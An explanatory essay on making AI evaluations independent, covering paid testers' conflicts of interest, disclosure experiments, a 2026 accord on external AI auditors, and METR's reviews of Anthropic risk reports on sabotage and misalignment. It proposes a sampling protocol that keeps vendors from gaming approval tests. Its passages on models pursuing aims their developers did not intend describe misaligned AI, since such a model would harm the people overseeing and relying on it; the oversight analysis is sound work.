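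The conflict can grow when testing is only part of what a firm sells. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) describes accounting firms that won clients by auditing them at a loss for a year or two, then needed to keep them long enough to recover the money. Many also sold the same client consulting services worth far more than the audit. An AI testing firm that hopes to sell monitoring software to the vendor it tests would face the same temptation to please its client.

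Even if every tester is honest, a vendor can gain by hiring several and choosing which result to report. Suppose five firms each test the shop's agent on 100 random conversations. If the agent's true pass rate is 86%, each firm has a 34% chance of measuring 88% or higher. The chance that at least one does is 87%, and the vendor can show the shop only that firm's report. To prevent this, the shop would need to know about every test the vendor commissioned, or choose the tester itself.

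Paying an outside tester in advance removes a different pressure, because the tester gets its money even if the client dislikes the result. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required clients to pay for ratings up front. An agency paid this way may still worry about getting the next contract.

Reputation does give auditors some incentive to be accurate. In a separate paper, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. A vendor with a good agent might similarly pay extra for a tester that buyers trust. But in Gujarat this incentive was far too weak to keep the reports honest.

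### Does it help to disclose the conflict?

Disclosure is the easiest remedy because the testing firm only has to state that the vendor paid for the test, and nobody has to give up any power. But experiments show that disclosure can make advice worse.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar. Each guesser saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but received advice from someone who had examined it up close. Guessers earned more if their guess was accurate. Some advisers also earned more if the guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about their incentive, and about $24 if the guesser did.

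Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than guessers who didn't know about it. The researchers suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and that some exaggerated because they expected the guesser to discount what they said.

In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who heard about an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker if the information came from someone other than the adviser or if people could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict were more likely to avoid one if they would have to disclose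 it. Disclosure may therefore do more good by discouraging conflicts than by warning buyers about them.

The coin experiments also show why a general warning is hard to use. If a report says only that the vendor chose the test cases, the shop can guess that 90% is too high but can't tell whether to subtract one point or ten. If the report says that hard conversations were half as likely as easy ones to enter the test, and gives the results for each, the shop can reweight the results to get 86% without having to judge anyone's motives.

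### The outside auditors that AI companies have promised

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Each company will set up internal safety controls and have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A committee of each company's board will review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

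Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on deadlines in early December. Each must form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. They set no deadline for the auditors' results.

Set beside the reform in Gujarat, this looks more like the old arrangement than the new one.

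| | Old arrangement in Gujarat | New arrangement in Gujarat | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | Researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central fund | Presumably the company, which hires the auditor |
| Who receives the report? | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator | A committee of the company's board |

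The last row may be the most important, because Gujarat's regulator could close a factory. The US weapons test office also gets some of its influence from its right to report directly to Congress. A board committee can act on a bad report too, but its members answer to the company's shareholders, who may lose money if a product is late.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could accept a narrow scope, find nothing wrong within it, and leave customers thinking the whole system is safe. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but anyone can check that the accord lacks these definitions. The proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of the auditors'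 work. The experience in Gujarat most strongly supports independent reviews.

The accord also concerns safety controls, not tests of whether a support agent handles 88% of conversations correctly. NIST published draft guidance for such tests in January 2026. *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. The guidance is voluntary, and a builder can follow it while testing its own model.

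### What METR saw and the public didn't

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on whether its models might cause catastrophic harm. The first was a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published with an internal review and METR's review. For a report on its Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy. METR (2026) published reviews of both the original report and a revised version, with an appendix explaining how the two reviews differed, so readers can see how Anthropic's changes affected METR's opinion.

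METR hasn't always agreed with Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such damage. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

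Anthropic still chose the reviewer and what to show it. METR assessed a case that the company had written and did not draw a random sample of the models' behavior.

The public also has to take METR's word for what the non-public material showed. One partial remedy is to list public and non-public evidence separately, as METR (2026) did when it reviewed the Opus 4.6 report. Another is to state whether the withheld material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. A tester who can't publish the shop's customer conversations could likewise state whether the unpublished ones would change the verdict.

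Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make outside evaluations useful now that major companies have promised access. For an approval test, much depends on what the outsider can access. An outsider might spend a month at the vendor's office, interview every engineer and read the source code, and still have to calculate a pass rate from only the 100 conversations the vendor chose. A plain list of last month's requests, with the right to pick any of them, would be more useful.

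### The case for testing in-house

Builders have good reasons for running their own tests. The shop's vendor knows the refund policy, holds the conversation logs and can test a new version overnight. An outsider has to learn the policy first, and may use generic customer questions that have little to do with the shop. When OpenAI's researchers forecast how models would misbehave, their forecasts were more accurate with the company's recent logs than with the public conversations that an outsider could have used.

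Outside tests can also be too infrequent. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' institute and the certification company AIUC that includes quarterly tests of AI agents. That is frequent for an audit, but a vendor that updates its agent every week would release about a dozen versions between tests, so the certificate would usually describe a version the vendor had already replaced.

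Wang's opinion piece *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals* (2026) presents in-house evaluation as a competitive advantage. That may well be true for the builder, which needs quick and detailed results to improve its product. But a test that helps a builder find faults can still give a buyer the wrong pass rate. Researchers who developed new methods for analysing DNA data knew those methods better than anyone, yet they reported beating rival methods more often than neutral researchers later found.

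Outsiders can be biased too. A testing firm that also sells repairs gains from finding faults, and one that wants publicity gains from finding alarming faults. Such a tester would err toward overstating faults, which is safer for the shop than missing them but might persuade it to reject an agent that would have served customers well.

A company can partly separate testing from selling without hiring an outsider. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Griffin and Tang on one credit rating agency, where the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the team that handled new business. The difference between the two teams' accuracy also predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the agency, so distance from the sale seems to have helped even without full independence. A large AI company could give the approval test to a team that has no part in the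 launch. Most of the young companies in the AlphaEval survey had no dedicated testers, so they would struggle to do this.

### Letting the builder supply the list and an outsider draw the sample

These arguments point towards a division of labour. The vendor contributes what only it has, which is the logs and its knowledge of the product, while an outsider takes over the decisions where a preference for passing does most damage. For the shop, it might work like this:

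1. The shop, not the vendor, chooses the outsider and agrees a fee that doesn't depend on the result.
2. The vendor hands over a numbered list of every request from June. The list needs only a time and a channel for each request, so the customers' messages stay private for now.
3. The outsider compares the list with records that the vendor doesn't control, such as phone bills and payments.
4. The outsider draws 900 numbers at random after the vendor has handed over the list, so that nobody can delete a request because it was drawn.
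5. The vendor prepares those 900 cases and runs the agent. It may ask to exclude faulty cases, with a reason for each.
6. The outsider rules on every exclusion, regrades a random sample of passes and failures, and publishes the score with the number of exclusions.

The third step doesn't take much work. Suppose the vendor's list lacks 10% of the requests that led to a refund. The outsider takes 30 refunds at random from the shop's payment system and looks for each one in the list. The chance that all 30 are there is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the outsider will almost certainly find the gap. If only 5% are missing, the outsider needs about 60 refunds for the same confidence. This check misses customers who asked for a refund and didn't get one, so the outsider would need another source for them, such as complaints to the shop's head office.

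The sixth step guards against one-sided exclusions. Say the agent passes 774 of the 900 cases, which is 86%. The vendor asks to drop 30 of the failures as faulty, which would raise the score to 774 out of 870, or 89%. If the outsider finds that only six are faulty, the score is 774 out of 894, or 86.6%, and the agent fails.

Parts of this are routine in other fields. Financial auditors pick invoices from a client's ledger, and also start from delivery records to look for transactions missing from the ledger. Colorado's election audits are a closer match, because the counties hold all the ballots but don't choose which ones are checked. Each county lists its stored batches of ballots, state officials roll dice in public to start the random draw, and the county retrieves the chosen ballots so that people can compare them with the machine count.

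No published approval test for AI agents appears to have used the whole arrangement. Utah's prescribing pilot comes closest, since physicians check every early case and the state says outside auditors verify the companies' figures. To simulate new releases, OpenAI drew random samples from its own logs, but it also filtered those logs and wrote the graders. METR has had access to private evidence and the freedom to publish, but in its reviews of Anthropic it assessed the company's own reports.

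Even under this arrangement, the vendor could tune the agent to June's requests if it knew the test would use them, and the manager at the shop who proposed the purchase may want the agent to pass as much as the vendor does. The shop would do better to have its finance department or the team that handles complaints choose the outsider, because they will have to deal with the agent's mistakes.
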